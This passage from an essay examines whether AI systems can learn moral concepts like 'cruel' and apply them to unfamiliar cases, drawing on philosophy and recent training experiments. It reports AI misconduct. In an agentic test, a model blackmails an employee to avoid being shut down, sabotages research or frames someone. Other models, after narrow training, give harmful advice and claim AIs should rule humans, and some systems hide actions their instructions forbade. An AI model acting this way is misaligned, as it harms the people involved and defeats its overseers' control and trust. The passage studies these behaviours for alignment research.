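In other words, the two trees are independent given *s*. Wentworth proposes that a natural concept carries a compact summary for which this is true. He also thinks there are gaps between such summaries, so two learners whose concepts of a tree are nearly the same probably have exactly the same concept. This would help explain why children learn "tree" from so few examples and then agree about most new ones.

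It is less clear that human values are among these concepts, although Wentworth has argued that they may be. One reason to think so is that a learner can't predict people without knowing what they care about. Someone who hears that a remark was cruel can guess that it hurt, that the victim's friends were angry and that somebody may have apologised, so "cruel" summarises a lot. Boyd's theory would be another reason, since a learner could discover his cluster of human goods by studying how people live, whatever the learner itself valued.

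Yudkowsky's essay suggests the opposite. If a concept's boundary depends on the particular mix of things humans value, a mind that did not share those values would have little reason to draw it in the same place. It might still need to know where humans draw the boundary, but then the concept it would find useful is "what people call cruel", which would leave out the villagers' jeering at the man with a stammer.

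The same thing can also belong to several natural groups. A dolphin belongs with sharks if we want to predict how it moves through water, and with cows if we want to predict how it feeds its young. The cost of care and the need for care might both be natural concepts, but an algorithm that learned from costs would still learn the wrong one. If Wentworth is right, a learner has far fewer concepts to consider and so needs fewer examples, but the examples still have to distinguish between the concepts that remain.

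### Training on some cases and testing on others

Several recent experiments tested whether language models can apply a value to cases that look quite different from the examples they learned from. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a small model from 2018, to identify which moral concern a situation involves. In their data, "kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "not telling my mom I smoke weed" are both labelled as undermining authority. The model learned its training cases but did much worse on new ones. In a simplified version with two categories, increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to about 210,000 did not improve accuracy on new cases in one dataset and barely improved it in the other. By contrast, accuracy on an ordinary test of whether a text is positive or negative kept rising towards 100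 per cent as examples were added.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models classify an unfamiliar moral situation correctly only when they have been trained on one with a similar meaning. But some of the errors may come from odd labels, which no learner can reliably predict. For example, throwing a child out of his own party is labeled as undermining authority. The model they tested, BERT, is also much weaker than those that Liga and colleagues tested, which distinguished acceptable from unacceptable conduct quite well.

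Larger models sometimes group unlike cases without being trained to. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security flaws and not tell the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, such as by giving harmful advice and saying that AIs should rule over humans. In another version of the training, the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, and the bad behavior did not spread to other conversations. The code was the same in both versions, so the spread depended on something like the apparent motive for writing it.

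This is fairly good evidence that the models had linked writing bad code to other, superficially different kinds of bad conduct. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, add that the bad behaviour is broad but uneven across test questions. The model's internal activity on those questions before the narrow training partly predicted which ones would produce it. The training also changed this activity in similar ways for the training prompts and the test questions. So some of the links probably existed already, and the models may have acquired them from human text, in which people condemn both sabotage and tyranny. If so, the experiments provide little evidence about whether a learner could find the links from descriptions alone.

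Bad conduct seems to spread easily, and developers want good conduct to spread too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to achieve this with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Their tests give the model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it. In one test, it reads in a company's emails that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misconduct after different kinds of training, along with the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

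| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| The model behaves well in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more discussion of ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row resembles Yudkowsky's problem. Every example showed the model behaving well in a situation very like the tests, yet misconduct fell by only seven percentage points. The correct behaviour fit many rules, including "finish the task and ignore the emails". When the examples also included explanations of why blackmail or sabotage would be wrong, the model had evidence about which features of the situation mattered.

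The advice data was still more effective for its size, even though the user faced the dilemma in these examples and the model only had to discuss it. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of automated tests. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the tests. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than a later model, Claude Opus 4.5.

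The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude wrote the answers and then revised them to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this revision, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. So advice on ethical dilemmas was not enough by itself, and the improvement may have come from the tone or care of the revised answers as well as their reasons.

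The advice also partly resembled the tests. In both, someone could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, and a model might pick up this pattern without a general grasp of right and wrong. Still, the results support the idea that a value learned from reasons can generalize further than one learned from verdicts. The reasons were full of words like "integrity" and "manipulative", so the model was again learning with the help of evaluative language.

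Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also report training that carried over to new settings. They had AI agents devise ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers had already decided which behaviours counted as deception or flattery, so the models had to recognise new examples of a known kind, which is easier than extending a value to something nobody has classified.

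Developers are not confident that training usually generalises as they hope. Lindsey (2026), writing for an Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Reece (2026), in *Alignment and distrust*, quotes a similar view from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment because more capable machines will work in situations less and less like their training.

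Lindsey's assessment is compatible with the success with advice, since one kind of training can generalise well even if most kinds do not. When training generalises poorly, the model might not recognise that a new case falls under the value, or it might recognise this and not act on it.

### Recognising a value without acting on it

In at least some of the misconduct in the blackmail test, the model recognised the blackmail and went ahead anyway. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model that wrote that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but called this an ethical grey area and proceeded because the stakes were high. After the training on advice, a model considering the same plan called it manipulative and unethical and rejected it.

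The way the researchers produced the advice supports the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised it using the constitution as a guide, and training on this advice then reduced the model's own misconduct. So the model could already give good answers about other people's dilemmas, at least with help, and the training changed how it acted when it faced dilemmas itself.

Yudkowsky thinks the real problem in building a friendly AI is communicating where the boundaries of a concept like "good" lie, and that beginners mistake it for the problem of making the AI obey. For familiar wrongs such as blackmail, today's models seem to have learned the boundaries fairly well from text, but getting them to act accordingly is a separate problem. Lindsey mentions AI systems that tried to cover up actions their instructions did not allow. This is hard to explain unless something in the system represented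 the action as forbidden.

Consistent misconduct can even be a sign that a model recognizes which actions are bad. A model that reliably gives harmful advice has to distinguish it from harmless advice, just as Hare's hard-bitten person could pick out kind people without valuing kindness. So when Betley's models behaved badly on a wide range of subjects, they may have been grouping bad actions quite accurately.

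These experiments are therefore only indirect evidence of how well models apply evaluative concepts to unfamiliar cases. In a more direct test, a model would judge an unfamiliar case in which it had no part and nothing to gain, and researchers would compare its verdict with the right one. But if the case is unfamiliar enough, people may not know the right verdict.

### Whether a new case already has an answer

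People can be unsure about a new case for different reasons. Most would agree that it is cruel to cause an animal severe pain just to save a few minutes in the kitchen, but they may not know whether a lobster feels pain when it is boiled alive. It seems natural to think that the question about the lobster already has an answer, which more biology might reveal. Schiavo's case is harder. Her parents disputed the diagnosis, but even people who accepted that she would never be conscious again disagreed about whether ending her life support was wrong.

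Yudkowsky expects many future cases to be like this, and says people would need full moral arguments to work them out. He leaves open whether people would be discovering an answer that their values already determined, or extending the concept by arguing and judging, so that there was no answer until they had done so.

Something like the second seems to have happened with "dead". In the 1960s, ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after her brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed that doctors count such patients as dead, and many legal systems later adopted a similar rule. The committee's reasons included the burden on families and hospitals and the need for organs to transplant. These are reasons to adopt a rule, not evidence that the patients had been dead all along.

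Adopting a rule is a less plausible way to settle whether something is cruel, as the dispute over bullfighting suggested. When people judge a new case, they usually think they could be wrong, and later generations often say they were. This is some reason to think there is an answer to find. But people can try hard to get something right even when the reasons they accept support two answers equally well. McDowell's appeal to shared human responses is a third option, since he doesn't conclude from it that people can apply "cruel" however they like.

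Supervenience seemed to guarantee a function from descriptions to verdicts, but that function covers every possible act only if every act already has a correct verdict. If some acts don't, people may have to choose a verdict for them. Supervenience still requires them to treat exactly similar cases alike, but it doesn't determine which verdict they should choose. Two communities could start with the same examples and reasons, apply "cruel" to different new acts, and both be using the word correctly.

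A learner's task depends on which of these views is correct. If the new case has an answer, a machine might find it before people do, as it might with the lobster. If people have yet to settle the case, the machine can only predict how they will settle it, which may depend on who takes part in the argument and which cases they consider first. No record of past uses of the word would contain that information. The machine's prediction could also influence the outcome if people heard it and found it persuasive.
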